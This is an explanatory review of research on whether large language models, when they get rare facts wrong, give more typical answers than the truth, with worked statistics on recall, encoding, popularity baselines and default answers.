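# Do Language Models Distort Rare Facts Toward Typical Patterns?

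## What does it mean to recall a rare fact "toward the typical"?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to predict how a piece of writing continues from an enormous body of text. This skill also lets it answer questions, though less reliably about obscure people, places and works than about famous ones. A separate question is whether its mistakes about obscure things have a direction, meaning that the model tends to give the common, expected answer instead of the unusual true one.

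*Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) asked several models where thousands of basketball players were born. An invented example is Tom Kowalczyk, a little-known player from Alliance, Nebraska, who spent most of his career with a team in Tulsa. One model might answer Chicago, which is a reasonable guess for any player because so many come from there. Another might answer Tulsa, because the city often appears near his name. A third might answer Warsaw, because Kowalczyk is a Polish surname. A fourth might answer Elko, Nevada, for no identifiable reason.

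Chicago, Tulsa and Warsaw are cases of drift toward the typical. Elko is just wrong.

The research literature has cases similar to all four. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024), Saynova, Hagström and colleagues give the example of a model completing "Adam Doe was born in" with "London", because "was born in" appears with London so often that the subject hardly matters. For the Tulsa kind, Ni and colleagues describe a model that names a film's producer when asked for its director. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) attributes this to a bias toward learning which words appear together rather than the relation between them. *E-BERT* (2019) gives an example of the surname kind, in which a model answers "Italian" for the French actor Daniel Ceccaldi because his name sounds Italian. To identify errors like the Elko one, Saynova and colleagues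 reword the question and class an answer as guesswork unless it stays among the model's top three for at least five wordings.

Sorting these errors is harder than the example suggests. Chicago has a large Polish-American population, so a model could answer "Chicago" because of the surname as easily as because of the sport. All these shortcuts also often give the right answer. A model that places Astrid Lindgren in Sweden may have stored her birthplace, or may have relied only on her Swedish-sounding name.

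The typical answer is the one most often right for questions of that kind, or for subjects that share a visible cue such as a surname. Tulsa fits this definition more loosely than the others, but it counts because the town most often printed beside a person's name is quite often the town they come from. Drift toward the typical means that wrong answers to rare questions are closer to the typical answer than chance and selection alone would make them. Chance matters because picking at random from real players' birthplaces would also produce Chicago fairly often. Selection matters because a model may already have most of the Chicago-born players right. The players it gets wrong then come mainly from smaller places, so almost any answer will look more typical than the truth.

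### How a model stores a fact and picks an answer

Nothing inside a language model resembles an index card with a player's details on it. Training leaves behind a very large set of numbers, the weights, after nudging them, passage by passage, toward values that make the next word of each passage more probable. (Strictly the unit is the token, a word or a piece of one.)

Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, gives a deliberately simplified account of how a model completes "Michael Jordan plays". The model represents each word as a long list of numbers, in which certain directions stand for properties. Beckmann compares these directions to sliders. One component carries the "Michael" signal to the position of "Jordan". Another combines the two and raises the slider for the person Michael Jordan. The weights attached to that slider raise others, such as "plays basketball"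 and "Chicago Bulls player". A further component carries this information to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts "basketball" as the next word. In this account, the fact is the link between one slider and another. Real models are more complicated. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, traced single facts through several layers of processing, often with a backup route, and consider how models store facts far from well understood.

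Parametric recall is answering from the weights alone, with no search and no document in the prompt. A recall failure occurs when a model has encoded a fact but does not give it in reply to an ordinary question. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) counts a fact as encoded if the model supplies it in more than half of its gradable attempts when the prompt recreates the context in which the fact first appeared. The prompt might be, for instance, a Wikipedia passage cut off just before the answer. In the paper's example, a model may be able to say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet be unable to say which famous band played its first gig there.

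The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and its answer is drawn from those probabilities. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) lists the words that an early model called BERT rated most probable for the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti. Rome and Florence tie for first, each with a log-probability of −1.8 (about 17% if the logarithms are natural), followed by Naples, Milan and Bologna. Florence is correct. All five are large Italian cities, as one would expect if the model had recognized the name as Italian and knew little else, but a model that had learned a little about Conti himself might produce the same list.

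The prior is the distribution of answers one would expect before considering the particular subject. The way a program turns a model's probabilities into a reply can exaggerate the prior. Suppose one in ten obscure players comes from Chicago, more than from any other city, and a model with no information about individual players reproduces these proportions exactly. A program that draws answers at random from the model's probabilities will say Chicago a tenth of the time, but one that always takes the most probable answer, as many experiments do, will say Chicago every time. This exaggeration comes entirely from taking the top answer, not from an error in what the model has stored.

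### What makes a fact rare, and how anyone can tell

A rare fact, or long-tail fact, is one that the training text states only a few times. Most facts are like this. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports that mentions of named things in one open training collection follow Zipf's law, meaning that the frequency of the k-th most common one is roughly proportional to 1/k^α. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) estimates α at 1.23 for concepts in a catalogue of scholarly works. At that exponent, the thousandth most common concept gets about one five-thousandth as many mentions as the most common one.

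A curve like this has no clear point where the tail begins, and both Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, and *TailNLG* (2026) note that there is no agreed definition, so researchers choose a cut-off. *TailNLG* separates out the top fifth of entities, which hold four fifths of all recorded statements, and counts the rest as tail. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Head-to-Tail*, divide entities into head, torso and tail so that each group holds a third of total popularity. Measured by votes on the film database IMDb, this puts 767 titles in the head, 4,113 in the torso and about 7.5 million in the tail. The tail therefore includes both the 4,900th most popular title on IMDb, which plenty of people have seen, and films with almost no audience.

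Counting mentions in the training text would at least give every fact a number, but most developers keep that text secret. Researchers instead use popularity, a measurable stand-in for how often an entity appears in the text. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) uses monthly Wikipedia page views, partly because they are easy to collect and partly because matching names to entities across billions of words is difficult and error-prone. Ni and colleagues use sitelinks, roughly the number of Wikipedia language editions with a page on the entity, and acknowledge that these are only proxies. *KGHaluBench* (2026) combines page views with links, page length and the number of recorded statements.

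All of these measure the entity, but a famous entity can have very rare facts attached to it. The name of Michael Jordan's first landlord, for example, is presumably obscure. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to measuring the rarity of a fact by counting documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. The difference matters most for the rarest facts, since counts of the subject alone no longer tracked accuracy on questions whose subject and answer shared fewer than five documents. But when Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of 300 matched documents, only a third contained enough to answer the question. Their counts did agree closely across five public text collections (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 means the same order), which gives some reason to think that a public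 collection can stand in for a secret one.

Smith and colleagues use the number of scholarly works on a topic, and point out that this mixes how often authors repeat a fact with how many different facts there are to repeat. Plain text search miscounts in another way. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Buffalo Bills football team. A search for the full name misses "the Bills" and "the team", while a search for "Buffalo" also returns mentions of the city.

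A few models are open enough for researchers to check whether Wikipedia page views reflect how often the training text mentions something. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that searches the whole training text of the OLMo models, which runs to trillions of tokens. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted mentions of 2,000 entities in 7.4 trillion tokens of OLMo text and compared the counts with page views. The average rank correlation was 0.76 over all the entities, but only 0.10 among the 200 least-mentioned entities of each type, and practically zero for people in that group. The design exaggerates this contrast somewhat, because the study kept only the two extremes of each list, which raises the overall correlation, and because any measure tends to correlate less within a narrow range. Still, page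 views seem good for separating famous entities from obscure ones and close to useless for ranking the obscure ones. A study that relies on them can compare rare entities with common ones, but it cannot show much about whether drift keeps growing as entities get rarer.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

"Models replace rare facts with common ones" can mean that models recall rare facts less accurately, that their errors lean toward the common answer, or that they make those errors with high confidence. Evidence of lower accuracy is not evidence for either of the other two claims.

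A model could get every obscure birthday wrong without drifting toward a typical answer, because birthdays are spread fairly evenly over the year and there is hardly a typical one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model asked three times for Kalai's birthday answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. Of the three answers, 1 January may be an exception, since forms and databases often use it as a filler.

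A model can also lean toward the typical without high confidence. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches the share of its answers that are right, so about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence should be correct. The model that says Chicago for every obscure player leans as hard as a model can, but it is perfectly calibrated if it gives each answer 10% confidence and a tenth of the players do come from Chicago.

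Confidence itself needs a definition, because there are several in use. Ni and colleagues take the average probability of the tokens in the answer,

$$c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} P(g_i \mid g_{<i}),$$

where $g_1, \ldots, g_T$ are the tokens and each probability takes the earlier ones as given. This is not the probability of the whole answer. If a model gives "San" a probability of 0.1 and then "Antonio" 0.7, the average is 0.4, while the chance of producing "San Antonio" is 0.07. Long names with predictable endings come out looking surer than they are.

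A model can also abstain, by declining to answer or saying "I don't know". *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures this choice before the model writes anything, by taking the model's score for the highest-scoring first word of an answer and subtracting its score for the highest-scoring first word of a refusal. Abstention makes drift harder to measure, because a model that declines most obscure questions leaves few errors to examine, and those few may be unrepresentative.

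A hallucination is a plausible false statement presented as fact. "Warsaw" and "Elko" are both hallucinations when stated as fact. The term applies whether or not the error leans in a particular direction. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that wrong answers don't always come from random guessing and that confident answers can be wrong.

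If errors do lean toward the typical, there are two main candidate causes. In interference, the model has stored the rare fact, but a more frequent fact that shares some of its wording or cues displaces it. Alliance is in the weights, but the model outputs Tulsa because Kowalczyk is much more strongly associated with it. In fallback, the model has stored almost nothing about the subject and fills the gap with typical details. Theories of reconstructive memory describe people doing much the same when they fill in a half-remembered event from a schema, their general knowledge of how such events usually go. Badhe and colleagues give the example of a model that, lacking anything more specific, describes someone born in eighteenth-century France as a peasant.

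A wrong answer alone rarely shows which of these happened. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4 who wrote *Choke*, a novel published in 1996. GPT-4 answered Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known novel with the same title, but Stuart Woods wrote the 1996 book. This looks like interference, and it is if GPT-4's weights store Woods's authorship. If they don't, the title was the only useful cue, and Palahniuk was the best guess.

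## Are rare facts missing from the model, or stored but hard to reach?

For several years, the usual answer was that rare facts are missing from the model. Kandpal and colleagues compared the document counts described above with the accuracy of BLOOM, a family of open models from 2022. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion weights, or parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when around ten training documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, and over 55% when around ten thousand did.

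Kandpal and colleagues tested whether models do worse on obscure questions because those questions are harder. They trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped most on questions that had originally had many such documents. It hardly changed on the rarest questions, because the first model had already done badly on them. When they gave models the Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, accuracy was highest on the rarest questions. So the rarest questions were easy in themselves, but the models had trouble answering them from their weights alone.

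Larger models did better, but extending the BLOOM trend suggested that a model would need 10^18 parameters to match human readers on questions about rare facts. The paper's introduction gives a different figure, 10^15, for "competitive" accuracy. Even the lower figure is several thousand times the size of the largest BLOOM model.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, found the same dependence on frequency in OLMo-7B, using 1,197 facts in 12 languages. The logarithm of the document count had a correlation of 0.93 with the probability of a correct answer. But the count is much less reliable for predicting whether the model will get a single fact right. In English, the best rule was to predict a correct answer whenever at least 108 documents mentioned the pair. This rule was right 82% of the time, only slightly better than always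 predicting a correct answer, since the model answers about 80% of the English questions correctly.

OLMo's results in other languages are early evidence that some facts are stored but hard to reach. When it got a fact right in another language, it almost always got it right in English too, but it often missed facts in the other language that it could give in English. It also got some facts right in languages whose text rarely mentions them, which Liu and colleagues attribute to transfer from English. They found that the model's internal representations of these facts were closer to the English versions than were those of the rare facts it missed. However, many of these successes were on questions with few possible answers, such as a country's continent or a person's religion, where guessing the typical answer would often work too.

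### Recall by model size and topic

Smith and colleagues put model size and rarity into one formula. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from energy, which has 8.6 million works in the OpenAlex catalogue, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, which has 32. The models produced 8,913 references. The automated service SourceVerify checked each reference's title, authors, year, venue and identifier against bibliographic databases, and a language model judged whether the reference was relevant. Multiplying the verification and relevance scores gives a quality score between 0 and 1.

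One author co-founded SourceVerify and so has a financial interest in it. The other four ran the reliability check, in which human reviewers rated 288 references. The service passed no invented references as real but failed to confirm 17 real ones.

The formula comes from 16 of the models, all of them "dense", meaning that every parameter takes part in producing every token:

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48\,\log_{10}P + 0.46\,\log_{10}S - 5.19), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

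Here $P$ is the number of parameters, $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constants make sense only if $P$ is in billions, because with $P$ as a plain count, every model would score above 0.999 on every topic.

For a model with 8 billion parameters and a topic with a million papers, the sum in brackets is 1.34 + 2.76 − 5.19 = −1.09, which gives a quality of 0.25. The same calculation for a larger model and a rarer topic gives:

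| Model size | Topic with 1,000,000 papers | Topic with 32 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 405 billion parameters | 0.81 | 0.35 |

The large model does better on the rare topic than the small model does on the popular one. By this formula, a model a tenth as large would need about 1,650 times as many papers on a topic to do as well.

The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in quality. Size alone accounts for 42%, and topic adds 18%. Much of the rest must come from how developers trained each model, since Llama 3.1 scored 0.32 and Qwen3 scored 0.05, though both have 8 billion parameters.

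Smith and colleagues also use the formula to estimate what it would take to fix the tail. The largest model they tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. They estimate that a score of 0.90 on the second topic would need about 50 trillion parameters, but their published constants give a smaller number:

$$\log_{10}P = \frac{\ln 9 + 5.19 - 0.46\,\log_{10}32}{1.48} \approx 4.52$$

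That is about 33 trillion. Rounding in the constants could raise this to 35 trillion at most, but changing the −5.19 by its standard error of 0.31 could raise it to 54 trillion, so neither figure deserves much weight. The formula also predicts too high a score for DeepSeek V4 Pro itself, 0.56 on the rural topic. That model is not dense, and Smith and colleagues note that such models fall below the curve.

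Their explanation of the curve bears directly on whether rare facts are missing. A model has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap, an arrangement called superposition. In terms of Beckmann's sliders, raising one slider slightly moves many others. Two random directions in a space of $N$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{N}$, and this overlap acts as background noise. The model recalls a concept when its signal $s$, which grows with its frequency $f$ in the training text, is stronger than the noise:

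$$s(f) > \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

On this account, a rare fact can be stored in the weights too weakly to be retrieved, so whether it is "missing" or "stored" is a matter of degree. Larger models have less noise, so they should recall rarer facts. Consistent with this, the median citation count of the real papers that Llama 3.1 recalled fell from 2,419 at 8 billion parameters to 806 at 405 billion. But this would also happen if larger models stored more papers. Smith and colleagues say that the data fit their account but don't rule out others.

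### Names and dates that fill the gaps

The weakest models' references repeat in a way that looks like drift. The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 produced 215 references, of which SourceVerify could confirm only 22. Eight of its nine political science references were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* (1971), with different publication years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared under all 24 topics. Smith and colleagues describe these surnames as common ones that the model reuses to fill a slot.

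This is probably fallback, but it is hard to count as drift toward the typical in the strict sense, because the prompt asked for any ten references and so there was no particular true author for "Smith" to replace. Smith is also a common surname among real researchers. The models always output their most probable next token, which exaggerates a common answer in the same way as answering "Chicago" for every basketball player.

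A model can also learn only part of a reference. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer-science topics and checked all 100 by hand. Fifteen were fully correct, 17 matched no known paper, and the other 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong. Among these 68, the title and first author were correct more often as citations increased, starting from fairly low counts, while the co-authors and journal were rarely right below about 1,000 citations. This is plausible because people discussing a paper usually mention its title and first author and leave the rest to the reference list. The comparison somewhat favors titles, since Niimi mainly used them to decide whether a paper existed.

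By contrast, whether the model got the publication year right was almost unrelated to how often the paper had been cited (a correlation of 0.04). Niimi suggests that the model does not recall the year and instead gives one from the period when the field was most active. If so, this would be a clear case of a model replacing a rare fact with a typical answer, even while giving the correct title and author.

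A simpler possible explanation, however, is that the model copied the year from the sample record in its prompt, which showed how to format the answer and was dated 2023. The prompt also specified "recent" papers. Niimi prints four faulty records as representative errors, and all four give 2023 for papers that date from 2020 to 2022.

### Testing storage and recall separately

All of these studies measure only whether the model gives the right answer, so they can't be used to distinguish a missing fact from one that is stored but hard to reach. Calderon and colleagues designed a test set, WikiProfile, to separate the two. It contains 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. They tested 13 models on it, sampling eight answers to each question.

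One of the facts is that bassist Bobby Paterson helped form the Scottish band Love and Money. In the encoding test, the Wikipedia passage says the band formed in Glasgow in 1985, names three other founders and stops at "along with bassist". In a second version, the passage ends with a question about the bassist instead. The fact counts as encoded if the model passes either version.

To test recall, Calderon and colleagues remove the passage and ask four questions. Two ask who the bassist was, one worded formally and one casually. The other two are reversed, and ask which band Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again. The fact counts as recalled only if the model gets all four right more than half the time.

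They call a fact rare if its page is in the bottom fifth by page views, and popular if it is in the top fifth. By this standard GPT-5 had encoded 90.7% of the rare facts and 98.4% of the popular ones. Without thinking, meaning without first writing out intermediate text, it recalled only 52.9% of the rare facts it had encoded, against 77.8% of the popular ones. Multiplying these figures gives the share of all facts in each group:

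| GPT-5 | Rare facts | Popular facts |
|---|---|---|
| Not encoded | 9% | 2% |
| Encoded and recalled directly | 48% | 77% |
| Encoded but recalled only with thinking | 24% | 16% |
| Encoded but not recalled even with thinking | 19% | 6% |

Without thinking, GPT-5 fails on 52% of rare facts and 23% of popular ones. Nearly three quarters of that difference comes from facts it had encoded.

Smaller models do seem to be missing many rare facts. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, had encoded 65% of rare facts and 88% of popular ones. The 1-billion-parameter version had encoded only 14% of all the facts, and recalled about 1%. The older view that rare facts are absent may therefore have been largely right about the models of its time.

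Multiple-choice questions give some further evidence that the facts are stored, without the help of a long passage. Among facts it had encoded, GPT-5 answered 74% of reversed questions correctly when it had to produce the answer and 91% when it could choose from four options. For questions in the original direction, the scores were much closer, at 83% and 86%. So the model often links Paterson to the band well enough to pick out the name, yet fails to produce it. But the options also let it rule out wrong answers, so a correct choice doesn't quite prove that it had stored the fact.

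### What thinking recovers

With thinking, GPT-5 recalls 79.3% of the rare facts it has encoded and 93.8% of the popular ones. Thinking narrows the gap from 24.9 percentage points to 14.5. Calderon and colleagues compare this to a person eventually remembering a word that was on the tip of their tongue.

Thinking helps even though the questions have no steps to work through. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Thinking to Recall*, using models whose thinking can be switched on and off. In one experiment, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking text with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy still rose, from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single "Let me think." helped less, so part of the benefit comes from the extra computation that a longer text allows. On the first set, however, accuracy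 fell again when the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

The content of the thinking matters too. Gekhman and colleagues took the related facts that the model had written down while thinking, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the model this short list with thinking switched off. The list produced most of the improvement that thinking had, measured by how often at least one of many attempts was right. Seeing related facts seems to make the wanted one easier to reach, which would be hard to explain if the model had never stored it. But the model generates the related facts itself, and when it invented some of them, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

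Thinking does not help every model in this way. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, it raised recall more for popular facts than for rare ones, which widened the gap from 24.0 to 27.2 points. In the data from Smith and colleagues, thinking raised the smallest Qwen3 model's score for references from 0.05 to 0.11, but lowered the scores of the two larger models from 0.23 to 0.17 and from 0.29 to 0.21. The runs with and without thinking also differed in how the program picked each token, so thinking may not fully explain these changes.

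### Does "encoded" mean stored?

The case for unreachable facts rests on the encoding test, in which the model gets a lot of help from passages with a median length of 100 words. A passage might help the model recall a stored fact, or it might contain enough clues for the model to work out an answer it never stored. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent the second possibility by having a language model reject guessable facts, such as that an airline based in Johannesburg is in South Africa. The smallest Gemma's score of 14% suggests that they largely succeeded, since it should have scored higher if guessing from the passage were easy. But a stronger model can infer more from the same clues, so GPT-5 might be able to work out more than 14% of the answers.

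The two measures also have different pass marks. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes at least one of two tests, but it must pass all four tests to count as recalling it. Suppose the passage makes no difference to a model, which passes any single test 70% of the time for rare facts and 87% for popular ones, with each result independent of the others. It would appear to have encoded 91% of rare facts and 98% of popular ones, almost exactly like GPT-5, but to recall only 24% of rare facts and 57% of popular ones. The gap would be much larger for recall than for encoding, even though the model has no special difficulty with recall.

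This example exaggerates the problem because results for the same fact are not independent, and GPT-5's actual recall is well above those last two figures. But some of the gap between encoding and recall must come from the scoring. The reversed questions also widen the gap. GPT-5 fails to recall about 35% of the facts it has encoded, but only 17% if only the two questions in the original direction count. A fairer comparison would ask the same question equally often with and without the passage.

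One result supports Calderon and colleagues' case. In models built for thinking, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly recalled, and at most 20% of the facts that were not encoded, so the encoding test does detect a real difference between facts. But the facts that pass it may be weakly learned rather than fully stored and hard to reach, which is roughly what the signal-to-noise account would predict.

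The rare facts in WikiProfile are also not very rare. Each appears in the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article, and developers are likely to include Wikipedia in their training text. A model that has encoded nine tenths of the WikiProfile facts could easily be missing a fact that appears only once, in a local newspaper's archive.

Even if every encoded fact is truly stored, the direction of the errors on WikiProfile is unknown, because Calderon and colleagues grade answers for correctness and do not report whether the wrong ones lean toward typical patterns. Interference would have the most opportunity to affect answers about the 43% of rare facts that GPT-5 has encoded but does not recall directly. But the model's wrong answers about those facts could all be as arbitrary as Elko.

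## When a model gets a rare fact wrong, is the wrong answer more typical than the truth?

To find out whether wrong answers tend to be more typical than the truth, researchers have to examine the wrong answers. Ni and colleagues did this with three sets of questions made from the public database Wikidata. Six models had to name the directors of 10,964 films, the performers of 2,157 songs and the birthplaces of 13,309 basketball players. One model was ChatGPT, in a version of GPT-3.5, and the other five were open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They mainly wanted to know why models are so confident in wrong answers, but they also checked whether the wrong answer or the true one had more sitelinks, and which of the two appeared with the subject of the question in more Wikipedia articles.

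For ChatGPT, roughly 40% to 70% of the wrong answers were more popular than the truth, depending on the set. Between 20% and 40% appeared with the subject in more articles than the truth did. Ni and colleagues conclude that a model that fails to recall a fact tends to produce a more familiar answer instead. Their detailed figures for ChatGPT fit this conclusion well for basketball players and badly for films:

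| ChatGPT | Films (director) | Songs (performer) | Players (birthplace) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 94% | 72% | 35% |
| Median sitelinks of the true answers it got right | 28 | 64 | 132 |
| Median sitelinks of the true answers it missed | 21 | 31.5 | 75 |
| Median sitelinks of its wrong answers | 5 | 39 | 186 |
| Distinct answers among its wrong answers | 79% | 82% | 13% |

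When ChatGPT gets a birthplace wrong, it usually names a much more famous city than the right one. Its 8,667 wrong answers include only about 1,150 different cities, much as small models reuse a few surnames to fill in references. Some of this repetition is to be expected, because many players do come from the same cities. For songs, the wrong performer is only slightly better known than the right one, and for films, the wrong director is far more obscure.

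The scoring may explain part of the result for films. For their work on confidence, Ni and colleagues gave a popularity of zero to any name they could not find in Wikidata or Wikipedia. If they did the same here, every invented or misspelled director's name would score zero and pull the median down.

### How popular would an unbiased guess look?

A finding that 40% to 70% of wrong answers are more popular than the truth means little without knowing what share chance would produce. Suppose a model knows nothing about individual players and guesses each one's birthplace by picking the birthplace of a random player. The guess and the truth then come from the same distribution, so when they differ, the guess will be more popular about half the time.

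Even a model with no bias toward popular places can give wrong answers that are more popular than the truth over half the time, because the facts it doesn't know are mostly rare ones. Suppose half of all players come from large cities and half from small towns, and the model knows 80% of the large-city birthplaces but only 20% of the small-town ones. Then 80% of the players it misses come from small towns. If it guesses by drawing at random from all players' birthplaces, it will name a large city for a small-town player 40% of the time (0.5 × 0.8). Another 50% of the time, the guess and the truth will be the same kind of place, and the guess will be the more popular of the two in half of those cases, or 25% of the total. Together, 65% of its guesses will be more popular than the truth.

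The general rule is simple. Rank all the true answers from least to most popular, and let $u$ be the position of a true answer in this ranking, from 0 to 1. A guess from the hat is more popular than that answer with probability $1-u$. The expected share of guesses that are more popular than the truth is therefore

$$\text{share} = 1 - \bar{u},$$

where $\bar{u}$ is the average position of the answers the model missed. In the example, $\bar{u}$ is 0.35.

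Ni and colleagues do not give $\bar{u}$, but their accuracy figures limit how low it can be. Selection has the largest effect if the model misses exactly the least popular answers. If the model gets a fraction $a$ of the questions right, $\bar{u}$ is then $(1-a)/2$, and the share of unbiased guesses that look more popular than the truth is

$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{1+a}{2}.$$

Selection can have little effect when a model gets almost every answer wrong. Qwen2.5 7B answered only 4% of the basketball questions correctly, so selection could raise the share of wrong answers that were more typical than the truth to at most 52%. The actual share was 73%. The 52% limit also applies to a model that knows, say, each player's country and draws at random from a separate pool of answers for each country.

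This table compares the share of wrong answers that were more popular than the truth with the ceiling for an unbiased guess:

| Model | Films: actual / ceiling | Songs: actual / ceiling | Players: actual / ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 56% / 86% | 45% / 68% | 69% / 57% |
| Qwen2 7B | 64% / 70% | 56% / 63% | 78% / 55% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56% / 61% | 60% / 56% | 73% / 52% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48% / 73% | 44% / 62% | 79% / 54% |
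| Qwen2.5 32B | 55% / 72% | 52% / 59% | 79% / 54% |

For basketball players, all five models are above the ceiling by 12 to 26 percentage points, which chance and selection can't explain. For songs, only one model is above it, and only slightly. For films, none is. A figure below the ceiling doesn't rule out a lean toward popular answers, because the right baseline is between 50% and the ceiling. But three of the figures for films and songs are below 50%, so in those cases the wrong answers tend to be *less* popular than the truth.

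ChatGPT's medians lead to the same conclusion. Unbiased guesses should be about as popular as the true answers to all the questions, including those the model got right. The median for all the true answers must lie between the median for those ChatGPT got right and the median for those it missed. For players, that range is 75 to 132, and the median for the wrong answers is well above it at 186. For songs, the range is 31.5 to 64, and the median for the wrong answers is inside it at 39. For films, the range is 21 to 28, and the median for the wrong answers is far below it at 5.

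### From popular to typical

The birthplace errors lean toward famous cities, but a famous city isn't always a typical answer. Paris is more famous than Chicago but a much less likely birthplace for a basketball player. A model that answered Paris for every player would score very high on sitelinks, even though Paris is not a typical birthplace for players. A better measure of typicality is how often each answer is true for questions of that kind, which anyone could count from the same Wikidata records.

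The models also always gave their most probable answer, which makes common answers overrepresented, as the Chicago example showed. The lean in the basketball answers is real, but this way of choosing answers could explain all of it.

Looking only at errors can also hide a tendency toward typical answers, because it leaves out typical guesses that happen to be right. Researchers had often used a set of 1,209 questions to study how the model GPT-2 XL recalls facts, because it answers them correctly. Saynova and colleagues judged that 510 of these correct answers probably relied on shortcuts such as the sound of a name.

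Some errors can't be called more or less typical than the truth because they don't give a specific wrong answer. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2024) sorted about 200 errors made by a small Llama 2 model and found that only a little over half named a wrong person, place or thing. The rest were vague or off topic. These proportions were about the same for obscure subjects as for famous ones.

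A proper test would therefore compare a model's answers to the questions it missed with many random draws from the true answers to all questions of the same kind. It would rate each answer by how often it is true for such questions, and it would include both the model's most probable answers and answers sampled from its probabilities. If only the most probable answers lean toward the typical, the lean comes from choosing the most probable answer. If the sampled answers lean that way too, the model's probabilities are skewed.

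### Tests in which every answer is equally common

Researchers can also account for chance in advance by choosing questions so that each possible answer is correct for the same number of them. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) built such a test for the early model BERT, covering 41 kinds of fact, such as place of birth.

In this test, the five most common true answers to each kind of question cover only 7.8% of the questions on average, but BERT's five most frequent answers made up 52% of its replies. Those five answers could be right for at most 7.8% of the questions, so they were wrong in at least 44% of all replies. BERT got 84% of the questions wrong, so more than half of its errors were one of its five most frequent answers for that kind of question.

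To find out where the defaults came from, Cao and colleagues hid the subject, giving BERT only a sentence like "[blank] was born in [blank]". For more than half of the kinds of fact, its answers had a correlation above 0.6 with those it gave when the subject was included, which suggests that much of its response depended on the wording. On an older test in which some answers were more common than others, BERT was right about where people had worked 11% of the time with the wording "used to work in", and 40% of the time with "was born in". The second wording is about birthplace rather than workplace, but it led BERT to cities that happened to be common answers in the test.

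This is strong evidence of default answers, though the model is now very old and very small. The test is also artificial, with London no more common than any other city, so even someone who knew exactly how many people really come from London would name it too often.

The defaults also depend on the language of the question. *X-FACTR* (Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) tested multilingual models in 23 languages and sorted more than 400 answers in English, Spanish and Greek by type of error. When asked in Greek about locations, the model often answered Athens. When asked in Spanish which instrument a musician plays, it usually answered the flute. The facts came from the same pool in every language, so these defaults must reflect the model's training text in each language more than the facts. Wrong entities of any kind, including these defaults, made up only 17% of the English sample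 and 29% of the Spanish one. In many other cases, the model repeated part of the question or produced something that could not be an answer, such as "Switzerland is named after him".

Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, used an even test for digits. Benford's law describes how often each digit comes first in many naturally occurring lists of numbers, such as populations:

$$P(d) = \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{1}{d}\right)$$

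Under Benford's law, the first digit of a number is 1 about 30% of the time and 9 less than 5% of the time. Shao and colleagues found that digits in the training text of an OLMo model follow this pattern closely. They then gave six open models seven kinds of arithmetic problem whose correct answers contain every digit equally often. The models wrote too many small digits. For Mistral 7B, the digit 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits in its answers, instead of 10%. The bias was much stronger in its mistakes, where the first wrong digit roughly followed Benford's law.

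Selection can explain very little of this. A wrong digit must differ from the right one, so a model that mostly misses large digits will give slightly more small ones in its errors. But even if every digit it missed were a 9, an unbiased error would be a 1 only 11% of the time. Shao and colleagues also traced much of the bias to a small group of the model's internal units. Switching these off corrected some of the wrong answers, which suggests that the bias was causing them. These are errors of calculation, not recall, but they show that a model can default to what is common in its training text even when nothing in the question justifies it.

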